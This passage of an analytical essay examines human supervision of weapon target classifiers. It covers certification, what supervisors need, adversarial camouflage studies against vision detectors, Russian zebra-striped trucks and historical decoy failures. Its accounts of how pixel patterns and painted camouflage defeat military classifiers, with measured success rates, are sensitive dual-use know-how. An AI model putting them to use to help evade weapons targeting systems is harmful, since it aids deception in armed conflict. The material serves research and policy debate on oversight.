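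By this standard she accepts the Tomahawk cruise missile for fixed, well-mapped targets such as buildings and bridges, because it matches the scene below with stored maps and does not use machine learning. In 2019 she rejected every weapon that relied on machine vision to find moving targets. She pointed to tests in which software that recognised a school bus on the road misidentified it when it was in an unusual position, such as on its side. Such positions are rare in traffic but common on a battlefield. She wanted people to keep the job for moving targets, though she noted that the Black Hawk case showed how badly they can do it. She argued that armies would have a duty to use machines if they ever proved better. She also wanted to end American weapons makers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

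Cummings admits that engineers don't know how to test learning software for conditions nobody foresaw. To be 95 per cent sure that a classifier's error rate is below 1 per cent in one set of conditions, testers need about 300 trials in a row without an error, because a classifier that erred 1 per cent of the time would get through that many only about 5 per cent of the time. Testing twenty combinations of terrain, season and equipment would take 6,000 trials without an error, and the enemy could still create a combination that wasn't tested. Certification therefore suits bridges better than weapon classifiers, because an enemy can change its behaviour once it learns how a classifier was tested.

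Certifying a weapon also does not prevent people from giving it the wrong target. In May 1999 the US Air Force hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with a satellite-guided bomb, killing three journalists. The bomb went where its operators sent it, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates and the review failed to catch the error. Cummings accepts that such mistakes happen, but says it is at least clear who is accountable for them.

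ARI would combine certification with human supervision. It wants Congress to require developers to document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before the Pentagon signs a contract. It also wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exempt defences that have to react faster.

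### What a supervisor needs

The conditional view, which falls between those of the defenders and the sceptics, is that supervisors help only when they have information the classifier lacks, time to use it and a reason to doubt the classifier's answer.

Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* considers meaningful oversight plausible if people keep independent inputs, but possibly illusory if they rely on the same inputs as the machine. Santoro's argument contains the same condition, because he rejects overrides by an operator who is short of time and has "no more information than the system itself possesses". His objection leaves room for a supervisor who has more information.

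The embassy and the church in Serbia, which an American crew spared the month before, show the difference information can make. Planners had chosen the wrong place both times, but the crew sent to attack the church had live video of the building, while the crew that attacked the embassy had only coordinates. In the Black Hawk case, the decisive information was on the radar plane but never reached the people who needed it.

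Software can also narrow a supervisor's attention. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes an officer watching a screen full of buildings and heat signatures while aircraft have minutes of fuel left and an AI highlights one building. The officer then tends to consider only that building, when it may be better to ask why the software did not highlight the others.

The time available for each targeting decision is hard to measure. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, an October essay on the American defence site War on the Rocks, divides a day by the thousand strikes widely cited for 24 hours of the recent war between the United States and Iran and gets about 86 seconds per decision. That assumes a single queue, whereas ten teams working in parallel would have over 14 minutes for each decision. The figure also leaves out targets that staff had reviewed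 before the war. How long a check takes depends on what the supervisor is already doing. The officer who spared the church was already watching the video, and he had about nine seconds between seeing a clear picture and steering away. ARI's five-second minimum would have been too short even for him, so it would rule out the most hurried approvals without making the rest careful.

Personnel shortages further reduce the time operators have to review targets. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece on Ukraine, says that frontline units there have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. It argues that a safeguard can remain in name after there are more targets than any operator can review.

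A reason to doubt is probably the hardest of the three to provide, because supervisors learn to agree with a classifier that is right nearly every time. Green thinks some designs are promising, such as having people record their own judgment before they see the software's answer, which can improve the combined result. But The Cipher Brief essay argues that having supervisors redo the machine's work removes much of the reason for using the machine, and that there is much less reason to have supervisors if they don't.

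Selective checking is one way to reduce the supervisor's workload. If a proper independent check takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 identifications a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. If a familiarity test sends only the least familiar 5 per cent to the supervisor, the work takes just over one shift. This could work well for snow, new equipment and odd camera angles. It is much less promising for good decoys, because the test would rate them as ordinary tanks and not send them to the supervisor.

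To catch an error, a supervisor needs useful information, enough time and a reason to doubt the classifier, all at once. If each condition holds for 70 per cent of the classifier's errors, and the conditions are independent, all three hold for only 34 per cent. An army can therefore do reasonably well on each condition and still have a supervisor who misses about two errors in three.

### Redesigning the supervisor's job

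Summers thinks armed forces can't keep their present form of oversight and also work at the speed AI allows, so they should redesign it. He is writing about software that gathers intelligence and proposes targets, not about the classifier in a weapon. He suggests using AI as a "live red team" that keeps testing each proposal against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. He also wants the software's reasoning left open to audit, because an army can't learn from a mistake if nobody can trace its cause. After an American strike in Kabul hit the wrong target in 2021, investigators could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed.

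A red team of this kind could give the supervisor a reason to doubt the classification, which more staff or more time does not. Whether it would help against deception depends on the information it uses. A second program that uses the same images and was trained on similar data may misclassify the same decoy, and the matching result would make the supervisor more confident in a wrong answer. A program that compares the image with radio intercepts, or with the previous day's pictures of the same field, is more likely to detect the decoy.

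Summers's strongest argument for keeping people involved uses an example in which the software has identified the target correctly. A commander responsible for many deaths is in a compound near an important cultural site, and is in touch with a faction quietly exploring a ceasefire. The strike would be lawful, and someone has to decide whether it is wise. That is a good reason to have a person there, but it doesn't show whether that person would recognise a decoy such as an inflatable tank.

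### Findings that would move each camp

Those who rely on supervisors should change their minds if trained soldiers, shown raw video of good decoys and unfamiliar terrain without the classifier's label, made mostly the same mistakes as the classifier. Extra time or better displays would not help much then, because the supervisor would have little to add. Those who rely on supervisors should also reconsider if realistic trials showed that supervisors rejected correct identifications more often than they caught errors.

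Sceptics who would let tested machines act alone should reconsider if supervisors with a realistic workload reduce total errors on tricks that the certification tests did not include. Their case would also be weaker if certified weapons had a record of failing against an enemy that changed its methods faster than engineers could retest the weapons.

If a classifier kept its measured error rate while a well-funded opponent spent months trying to break it, that would answer the objection about reliability from those who would prohibit the weapons. No experiment on identification could address Hehir's concern about targeted killing and proliferation.

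The conditional view is the easiest to test, because an army can vary the conditions. Researchers could give some supervisors an independent source of information and others only the classifier's label, vary the time allowed, and warn half of each group when an input looks unfamiliar. If supervisors caught about the same share of the classifier's errors throughout, the conditions would not matter and one of the simpler positions would be right. If that share rose sharply only when supervisors had independent information, enough time and a warning, the remaining question would be how often they have all three in battle.

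## Patterns made to fool classifiers, and what people see

Adversarial patterns should be the kind of deception that human supervisors are best placed to catch. They are designed to fool software, so a person looking at the same picture may still see a frigate or a truck. Where that happens, the person and the classifier make few of the same errors. How often it happens depends mainly on how long the person looks and whether the picture reaches them at all.

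### How a small change can move a classifier

A classifier computes its score for "tank" by adding up many small contributions from the pixels. Real classifiers do this in many layers, but a single layer is enough to show the weakness. Suppose an image is 800 pixels square, or 640,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white, and each pixel raises or lowers the tank score by 0.001 times its brightness. Changing every pixel by 0.03, up or down at random, shifts the score by only about 0.02, because the effects nearly cancel. But if each pixel changes by 0.03 in whichever direction lowers the score, the effects add up and the score falls by about 19, far more than the lead of 5 that tank had over truck in the earlier softmax example.

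To a person, both altered images look like a tank seen through faint grain. People recognise a tank by its outline, tracks, turret and surroundings, and a 3 per cent change in brightness disturbs none of these. An attacker with a captured copy of the software can calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel instead of finding a pattern by trial and error.

A pattern painted on an object exploits the same weakness with far fewer pixels, since it covers only a hull or a roof. Each pixel therefore has to change much more, which is one reason such patches tend to be garish. The pattern also has to keep working as the angle, light and distance change, but this is possible. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an Economist article, describes a plastic turtle from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose shell pattern led a computer to classify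 it as a rifle, though anyone who picked it up would have seen a turtle.

### Tests on vehicles, ships and aircraft

Military researchers have mostly tested such patterns by altering images rather than painting equipment. The clearest demonstration of how much a faint change can degrade a detector comes from van Lier and colleagues, whose pattern covered the whole image and altered each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the detector misses vehicles or draws false boxes. On daytime infrared film, a pattern computed from two of the nine vehicles cut the score on the other seven from 0.62 to 0.02. The average reduction was 87 per cent on night-time infrared film and 75 per cent in visible light, where the score for the T-72 tank fell from 0.93 to 0.20.

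In a companion test across distances, the pattern reduced the score by 89 per cent. The same pattern with its pixels shuffled reduced it by 16 per cent, and random noise of the same strength reduced it by less than 1 per cent. The effect comes mainly from how the pixels are arranged, much as in the arithmetic above.

The team chose the pattern's strength by balancing how well it fooled the detector against how visible it was. At 4 steps the detector still scored 0.39, compared with 0.59 on unaltered footage, and from 9 steps the pattern became easier to see. But they judged visibility by looking at the images themselves, without a panel of viewers, and they acknowledge that trained operators might notice what untrained people would miss. They also point out that an operator could suspect a problem without seeing the pattern, because it makes all detections disappear, and a detector that suddenly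 reports no vehicles on a busy road should raise concern.

The patterns were much less effective when the camera changed. Patterns computed for one type of film cut the score by only 2 to 42 per cent when applied to another. A supervisor with a second camera has good reason to doubt the software if that camera shows vehicles that the first camera's software has missed.

*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020) tested patterns that a navy might paint on a frigate to make a classifier label it a civilian vessel. The researchers, most of them from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, edited patterns onto marked areas of frigates in photographs, blurring the edges and letting a little of the original show through to imitate paint. One pattern, computed against a classifier trained only on frigates and cruise ships,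 fooled that classifier on five of six photographs. It had no effect on three classifiers trained on a much broader collection of 93,000 ship photographs.

The pattern succeeded on five of only six photographs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 per cent to nearly 100. Its failure against the other classifiers is more informative, because an enemy rarely knows exactly which software it faces. The team then computed a pattern against four classifiers at once, aiming only to make them less confident. Each classifier labelled at least two of the six frigates civilian and at least one military. The researchers tested this pattern only on the classifiers used to make it, so it may do worse against others.

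They also ran a control that matters for the trucks discussed below, putting checkerboards or pieces of cruise ships in the same places on the frigates. Every classifier still confidently labelled the frigates military, so odd paint alone was not enough to fool them. Nobody showed the altered photographs to sailors, who would presumably have noticed the strange panels and still recognised a frigate by its guns and masts.

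A patch that stands out can also reveal the object it is meant to hide. In-Q-Tel, an American non-profit that invests in technology for the intelligence agencies, published a test of this by its data scientist Van Etten in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*. He took ten patches from two academic papers and pasted them, at random sizes and positions, on 1,667 satellite image tiles. He trained a detector to find the patches using most of these tiles, then ran it on 1,029 separate test images. It scored 0.999 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. He concluded that if software can find the patches so easily, it matters much less that they confuse an aircraft detector, and questioned whether they count as camouflage at all.

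The test supports that conclusion only for those ten patches, because the detector had trained on the same designs and an enemy can print new ones. It also involved no people, so it only indirectly supports the common belief that patches are obvious to the eye. If a patch detector did generalise to new designs, it would be most useful to a supervisor as a warning that somebody has tried to hide something, a reason for doubt that a confidence score does not give.

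The obvious next step for designers is camouflage that works on both people and classifiers. In *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*, Schwegmann (2022) observes that the features that catch a person's eye differ from those a classifier uses, which depend on its training data and are hard to discover. He proposes using tools that highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's decision, designing camouflage against those parts, and then evaluating the result with human observers as well. He refers to the best possible trade-off, because a colour scheme that disrupts the features the software uses can make a vehicle stand out against a wood.

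Since the invasion of Ukraine began, designers have tried to reduce that trade-off by restricting patterns to colours close to those of NATO camouflage netting. Such patterns can make a detector miss an object, detect it with less confidence, or report many low-confidence false detections. The false detections burden even a supervisor who isn't deceived, since somebody has to sort through them. If a pattern in these colours also hides a vehicle from trained observers, the supervisor loses the advantage they had with garish patches. Trials with observers would have to establish how often that happens.

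### What people see in the same images

Researchers have shown adversarial images to people, but they used everyday photographs and abstract textures rather than tanks. In *Adversarial examples that fool both computer vision and time-limited humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) flashed each picture for roughly 70 milliseconds, then showed a jumbled image to cut short further processing. Viewers then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. When the researchers had altered a picture to make several classifiers mislabel it, viewers also chose the wrong label more often. The same pattern caused fewer errors when it was turned upside down, so reduced image quality alone doesn't explain the effect. When a picture showed neither option, viewers' choices leaned towards the label that the pattern favoured.

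These patterns can fool people too, at least when they see a picture for only 70 milliseconds. That is long enough for one quick look, whereas someone with a few seconds can look again, move their eyes to the wheels and compare the parts.

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess the label a classifier gave an image. In the first of their eight experiments, about 200 people looked at 48 images, mostly abstract textures and shapes, that a classifier had confidently labelled as everyday objects. For each image, they chose between the classifier's label and another label from the set. They picked the classifier's label 74 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

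People can therefore often see why a classifier went wrong without making the same mistake. Someone may understand why yellow and black stripes made a machine answer "school bus" while knowing that there is no bus. This may help a supervisor recognise a typical machine mistake, or it may make a wrong label on the screen look reasonable. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the participants knew they were predicting the machine's answers and were not asked to correct them. Choosing between two labels is also much easier than naming an object without any options.

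The third experiment tested changes that are hard to see. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat when neither showed one. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps out of 255, a quarter of the limit that van Lier and colleagues used.

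So the flash is not the whole explanation, and human vision does share some of the sensitivity that attackers exploit. But this task can detect very small effects. A person who has to choose between two vases may pick the "cat" one slightly more than half the time and still call both vases. A supervisor has to say whether the object is a truck, and a slight leaning towards another label will rarely change that answer unless the picture was already doubtful.

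Which of these results applies therefore depends mostly on viewing time. The five-second minimum that ARI wants Congress to impose is about seventy times as long as the flash in the 2018 experiment, and in five seconds of clear video a person should recognise a patterned truck as a truck. Someone glancing along a wall of screens may look at each for a few tenths of a second, which falls between the two conditions. To find where the effect fades, researchers would have to show the same military images for times ranging from a tenth of a second to several seconds.

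More time to look can't add detail that the picture lacks, however. In one of van Lier and colleagues' tests, the detector scored 0.86 on vehicles without any pattern at 1,000 metres and 0.10 at 4,500 metres. A person also has less to go on at the longer distance, so a pattern's slight influence could matter most there.

### The zebra trucks

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of army trucks painted in black and white stripes, which they said would confuse Ukrainian drones' automatic tracking, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* describes two designs, one of fairly straight stripes and one of leaf-like swirls, both covering most of the vehicle, including the wheels and tyres. They resemble the dazzle paint of British warships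 in the First World War, which was meant to fool the human eye and made it hard for a submarine officer at a periscope to judge a ship's course and speed.

One threat to the trucks was the Hornet, an American-made drone whose targeting software was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. Ukraine has used it since the spring to strike supply vehicles between 30 and 180 kilometres behind the front, and each drone costs about $4,600, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian report that draws on The Telegraph. Strikes at those distances quadrupled between February and May, and Tochnyi, a group that monitors the war from open sources, located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May.

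The stripes are probably not an adversarial pattern in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that anyone computed them against a particular classifier. They look more like unfamiliar conditions created on purpose. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes trucks unlike the images the classifier trained on. This is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee success. The Norwegian checkerboards were also unlike anything in a ship classifier's training set, and they failed. However, they covered only part of each ship, while the paint covers nearly the whole truck.

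TWZ calls the striped trucks far more conspicuous than ordinary ones and thinks the paint is useful only where no Ukrainian is likely to see it, even through a camera. Defense Express, a Ukrainian military technology publication quoted by Vesti.bg, expects the stripes to have little effect on a human operator, except perhaps a psychological one, and adds that an operator with a thermal camera might not notice them. Software that works on infrared images may not detect them either. Infobae reports that people still fly most combat drones remotely and that the markings would hardly fool them.

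A truck that confuses the classifier may be unmistakable to the pilot, but whether this helps depends on who searches for targets. On the Hornet, the onboard software may pick out targets that the operator then confirms or adjusts, and one operator can supervise several drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026). A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology platform, insisted that a human always authorises the strike. But a human can only authorise strikes on trucks that have already been found, and TWZ assumes that the paint is meant to work earlier, while the drone is searching by itself.

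If 100 striped trucks pass below and the classifier flags 30, an operator who recognises every truck on the screen will approve all 30, and the other 70 will drive on. If the operator also watches raw video from five drones in turn, spending a fifth of the time on each, they might spot 14 of the 70, or 20 per cent. A pattern that made a bus resemble a missile launcher would be far easier to catch, because a system that requires approval shows the operator every false alarm. This kind of supervision is therefore much better at preventing mistaken attacks than at finding striped trucks. Missed trucks are a disadvantage for the army, but they are lost opportunities rather than attacks on the wrong people.

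The stripes may not work for long. In Radionavigation Lab's account, Humphreys expects any particular paint job to be effective only briefly, because engineers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks*, a report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, found that experts agreed. A retrained drone could even learn to hunt for the stripes, and TWZ notes that nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, though that advantage would end once somebody painted stripes on a wreck. The swirls suggest that painters can change designs too. TWZ cites a warning from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, that programmers could spend enormous effort on one pattern and gain very little once the next appears.

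Moore's example was the old tyres that Russia had laid across the wings of parked bombers since 2023. She said the tyres made it hard for many computer vision models to identify the aircraft. People recognised both the bombers and the tyres in satellite images published in the press.

Supervisors can probably help most in the period after striped trucks first appear and before the classifier is retrained. A pilot can recognize a striped truck as a truck without any training data, and can tell the engineers about it that evening. But Ukraine aims to produce 10 million drones in 2026, according to Infobae, and as software takes over more of the flying, fewer people will be watching the raw video in which a striped truck is easy to see.

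No published figures compare losses of striped and plain trucks. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because units probably paint the trucks that drive the most dangerous roads. TWZ writes that the stripes' effect remains to be seen.

### How rarely researchers include the person

Research on attacks has grown enormously but has almost ignored the supervisor. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, started with 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025, listed by the researcher Nicholas Carlini. They searched titles and abstracts for 15 terms related to people, which left 5,719 papers, then compared those abstracts with descriptions of six human topics and checked the results by hand. Nine papers, about one in a thousand of the original list, dealt meaningfully with human factors. Four concerned trust, three ethical or social implications, and two human perception.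 None fell under human-in-the-loop systems or the effect on decisions.

The count is probably a little low. It includes no 2023 paper on human perception, although Fan and colleagues cite the Veerabadran experiment, published that year. The experiments by Elsayed and by Zhou and Firestone came out before the period began. Even if the search missed nine relevant papers for every one it found, the total would still be under 1 per cent.

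Fan and colleagues observe that most studies involving people test them and the classifier separately, on the same images. This usefully measures how much their errors overlap, but not what happens when a person sees the classifier's output and has to decide whether to overrule it, for example when it misses a striped truck or labels a patched bus "launcher". Their own study of the combination is a simulation without human participants, and it assumes that attacks can't deceive the human. That is a fair assumption for a zebra-striped truck in clear video, but whether a netting-coloured pattern on a distant vehicle would deceive a person still has to be tested.

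None of the experiments and tests described here had a person supervise a classifier under attack. A trial like the one outlined earlier could easily do this by including footage with and without the patterns. The operators would need to monitor a realistic number of feeds, because showing them one truck for ten seconds would mostly confirm that people can recognise trucks.

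## Decoys and camouflage that fool people

Stripes on a truck can make a classifier fail even when any person looking at the truck would recognise it. Decoys and camouflage are a harder test for a human supervisor because they have often fooled trained observers. The record of these failures is biased, though, because investigators record the dummy tanks that pilots bombed but rarely the ones that pilots recognised and left alone.

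### Whaley's count of deception in war

*Stratagem* (Whaley, 1969) was an early attempt to measure how often deception works. It lists every case Whaley knew of between 1914 and 1968 in which strategic surprise or strategic deception opened a war, a campaign or a major battle, a total of 68 cases in 16 wars. Whaley defines deception as an act intended to mislead, and surprise as a sudden military action that the victim did not predict. Of the 67 cases he tabulated, 49 involved both, 11 involved only surprise and 7 involved only deception. Surprise therefore followed deception in 49 of 56 cases, or about 88 per cent.

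That figure is probably too high because of how Whaley found his cases. He explains in the 2007 reprint that only six came to him already labelled as deception, so whenever a source reported surprise, he looked closely for signs of deception. This is a good way to uncover forgotten tricks, but it finds successful ones more readily than failed ones. Suppose commanders tried 100 deceptions and half of them produced surprise. If the search finds 90 per cent of the successes and 10 per cent of the failures, the list will hold 45 successes and 5 failures, and deception will seem to work 90 per cent of the time.

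Whaley also counted errors broader than mistaken identity. His victims misjudged where, when or whether an attack would come, and a classifier doesn't answer those questions. A classifier shown a harbour full of dummy landing craft would probably label them landing craft and pass that false information to the same commander.

Whaley found that some fairly specific warning reached the victim in every case. These victims had several sources and knew the wider situation, but they still got it wrong. He names the victim's preconceptions, which deceivers exploit, as one cause of surprise. In a later database of 131 historical cases, planners had built 110 deceptions around something the enemy already believed. A supervisor who asks what the enemy would do, as Petrov did, is relying on the same beliefs that a good planner tries to exploit.

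### The hunt for Scud launchers

In January 1991 Iraq began firing Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, many of them from truck-mounted launchers. During the 43-day war, coalition aircraft made roughly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with Iraq's missiles. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more.

Thomas Keaney and Eliot Cohen, who wrote the 1993 summary of the Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official American review of the air campaign, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any mobile Scud launchers. Frontline's *weapons* page reproduces the passage. The crews had mostly hit real objects, but most if not all of these now appeared to be decoys, tanker trucks and other vehicles that looked like launchers on infrared and radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three* reports that United Nations inspectors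 also found no hard evidence of a destroyed launcher. During the war, American commanders had announced that 16 mobile launchers were destroyed. Time later reported that Iraq denied losing any to the coalition, and that a Pentagon spokesman conceded the damage "was less than we previously thought".

Nobody knows how many of the roughly 100 claims involved decoys. Iraq tended to operate its missile units in areas with plenty of other traffic, and a crew can bomb a tanker truck by mistake without any deception. Suppose a search area holds 20 launchers and 1,000 tanker trucks, and a crew recognises 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 5 per cent of the trucks for launchers. The crew will report 18 launchers and 50 trucks, so only about a quarter of its claims will be right. The actual result was worse, which fits Keaney and Cohen's judgment that the signatures were impossible to tell apart.

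A classifier working from the same infrared and radar data would probably have made much the same mistakes, though it might have searched faster. More than 80 per cent of the launches took place at night. Crews of orbiting strike aircraft saw 42 launches but located the target well enough to release weapons only eight times. A launcher could drive five miles in ten minutes, which meant searching an area of 78 square miles. Software that examined every vehicle in that area would have flagged more launchers, but also more tanker trucks.

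Software might also have had the advantage of a more consistent standard of evidence. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, American forces came under enormous pressure to do something about the missiles. People under that kind of pressure may accept weaker evidence than usual. A classifier's threshold for reporting a launcher stays where engineers set it, although commanders under the same pressure could have told the engineers to lower it.

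### Kosovo and the missing wrecks

Between March and June 1999, NATO aircraft tried to destroy Yugoslav army units in Kosovo, flying mostly at medium altitude to avoid air defences. The rules required pilots to positively identify each target. *Disjointed War*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, gives three counts of the equipment they hit.

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
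|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO's count came from a team that visited 429 locations and examined 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. The Independent reported that the team found 26 wrecks on the ground and accepted another 67 strikes because several sources supported them. The team classed 19 reports as duplicates, could not confirm 60, and found that nine strikes had hit decoys.

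Decoys therefore account for only 5 per cent of the claims, far fewer than the campaign's reputation suggests. The true share is probably higher, because some of the 60 unconfirmed strikes and some of the 67 that NATO accepted may also have hit decoys. The team counted a strike as successful if two sources confirmed that a weapon had landed on what appeared to be a valid target. Those sources could be the pilot's report and the cockpit video from the same aircraft, and a decoy that fooled the pilot could easily look real on the video too.

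General John Corley, who led the assessment, attributed the shortage of wrecks to Yugoslav soldiers quickly removing damaged equipment. Pilots had told his team that vehicles they hit one day were gone the next. *Disjointed War* gives several reasons to doubt that this explains much. A separate munitions team, which inspected almost all the reported sites, found no drag marks. The Yugoslav army had few vehicles able to haul a tank, and using them would have exposed them to attack. Yugoslavia's declared tank holdings fell only from 1,025 to 1,016 during the year, although the country reported these figures itself and they can change for reasons other than combat losses. Fisk (1999), in *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato*, reported that NATO officers logged 250 undamaged tanks leaving Kosovo in the first stage of the withdrawal alone.

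Newsweek's count has problems too. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, traces it to a working draft by one part of the munitions team and denies that anyone suppressed a finished report. Counting wrecks also misses tanks that lost a track or an engine and were repaired by their crews. John Barry, one of the Newsweek reporters, replied in a letter to the magazine that Corley's team could build a case for only 77 tanks, and reached 93 by reclassifying 16 strikes it had first logged as repeat hits.

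RAND's researchers were uncertain about the extent of the damage but thought aircraft had probably destroyed few vehicles outright. Even if NATO's count of 93 is right, almost half of the pilots' 181 claims were wrong or unsupported. If only the 26 wrecks count, about 14 per cent of the claims were right.

The Los Angeles Times (July 1999) reported that many of the supposedly damaged tanks were dummies made of wood draped with plastic sheeting. A NATO pilot writing for NDU Press (2019) recalled that decoys multiplied as the war went on, which would make sense if Yugoslav soldiers saw that the decoys were drawing bombs.

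From medium altitude a pilot sees little more than a tank's size and outline, and a wooden frame can reproduce both. A classifier given the same picture would have had no more information. One trained only on real vehicles would also have had no category for decoys, so it might have done slightly worse than a pilot who knew decoys were in the area. Software that logged the position of every strike would have helped with the 19 duplicates, but it would not have helped identify targets.

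Neither the Yugoslav count nor the Scud count shows how often pilots saw through decoys, because neither includes the number of decoys set out. Pilots who attacked nine dummy tanks would have rejected or overlooked 91 per cent of the dummies if Yugoslav soldiers had set out 100, but only 10 per cent if the soldiers had set out ten.

### Real and dummy tanks in the laboratory

An experiment can measure how often dummies fool people because the researcher knows how many dummies there were. One experiment tested 28 people aged 18 to 56, most of them connected with the Finnish Defence Forces as officers, civilian staff or conscripts. They were not professional image analysts, but their background was closer to the job than that of most volunteers. The researchers collected nine photographs of real tanks and nine of dummies from the internet, and made a second version of each by blending in a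 camouflage pattern at 40 per cent strength.

Eight of the participants did a speed test. In one block of pictures, they pressed a key as quickly as possible when they saw a real tank and did nothing when they saw a dummy. In another block, they did the reverse. They repeated both tasks with the camouflaged versions. Each block had 40 pictures that required a key press and 10 that did not.

The researchers measured errors, speed and sensitivity, a standard score for how well someone separates two categories. Sensitivity, written d′, is

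d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A viewer who presses for 95 per cent of the real tanks and 20 per cent of the dummies scores 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. A viewer who presses equally often for both scores zero.

Participants were slower with dummies than with real tanks, made more errors and had lower sensitivity. Camouflage also slowed them down, but it did not raise their error rate or lower their sensitivity. The researchers attribute the difficulty to dummies and camouflaged tanks showing less of the roughness and fine contour that viewers use.

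The other 20 participants looked at each picture for six seconds while a headset tracked their eyes, then said whether the tank was real. With dummies, they looked at the tank more and switched less between it and the background. With camouflaged tanks, they looked outside the tank more and switched more often. This suggests that camouflage takes up a supervisor's time, which may be short, even when it does not cause a wrong answer.

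Eight people are too few to say how large the effects would be among soldiers generally. With only 18 photographs, viewers could have learned individual pictures over blocks of 50. Everyone knew that dummies were present, whereas a supervisor may have no reason to suspect one. Blending a pattern into a photograph makes poor camouflage because it does not match the tank to the trees behind it. Error rates in war could easily be higher.

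The researchers did not run a classifier on the photographs. Doing so would take little extra work and would show how much the software's errors overlap with the viewers'.

### Dummy launchers and a painted helicopter

As with the Scuds, American intelligence analysts could not tell in April 2026 how many of the Iranian missile launchers hit by US and Israeli strikes were real, according to Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), a short summary of a New York Times story. Iran was using many dummy launchers, hiding real equipment in caves and bunkers, and repairing underground sites, often within hours of a strike. Nobody can work out an error rate without a count of the dummies or the launchers, and a second-hand summary of a newspaper story is thin evidence.

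But these analysts were still unsure, even with satellites, time and other kinds of intelligence. The crews in 1991 failed differently, by confidently reporting kills. A classifier might give one good dummy after another a score of 0.97, while analysts who have learned that dummies are in use can doubt every reported kill. Their doubt can improve the next day's targeting, though it came too late for the missiles already fired.

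People can also wrongly suspect a decoy. On 4 March 2026 the Israeli military published a video of a strike on an Iranian military aircraft. Social media users said that the target was a helicopter painted on the ground, because its rotor blades seemed to stay in place after the explosion. NDTV (2026) reported the claim but also cited unnamed experts who said that ordinary paint could hardly have produced the heat signature and shadow in the video.

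The experts' reasoning is sound but limited. A thermal camera responds to a surface's material as well as its temperature, so metallic paint might make a helicopter-shaped patch look colder than the ground around it. The paint would not produce a warm engine or a shadow that moves with the sun. A person could check the shadow by comparing two pictures taken an hour apart. Software written to compare pictures could do the same, but a classifier that takes one picture at a time could not. From directly overhead, with the sun high, both the person and the classifier might mistake a good painting for a helicopter.

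If the helicopter was real, the social media users made the equivalent of a false override. Once people know that an enemy uses decoys, some will start mistaking real equipment for decoys, which may help the enemy almost as much as the decoys themselves.

### Drones that imitate armed drones

Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its long-range attacks on Ukraine. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya imitate the armed Shahed on radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) cites media reports that decoys make up half of the drones in these swarms and cost less than $10,000 each. Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post and now runs a company that makes decoys, so he has experience of the subject but also a financial interest in it.

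The trick depends on a Luneburg lens, a ball that bends incoming radio waves so that they meet at a point on its far side. A metal cap there sends them back the way they came. A radar operator judges size partly by radar cross-section, the area of a metal sphere that would return the same echo. For an ideal lens of radius r and a radar of wavelength λ, the radar cross-section is

4π³r⁴ / λ²

At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, an ideal spherical lens with a radius of 5 centimetres has a radar cross-section of about 0.9 square metres, more than a hundred times its physical cross-section. Doubling the radius would make the echo sixteen times stronger. Real lenses return somewhat less, but a small, cheap lens can still make a foam drone look much larger to radar than it is.

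A person watching the radar and a classifier fed by it receive the same false echo, so if they rely on it alone, they will make the same mistake. Speed, height or flight path might give some decoys away to either of them. Maurin expects that a system trained on confirmed examples would learn to label known decoys, but he presents the effect of decoys on classifiers as a hypothesis.

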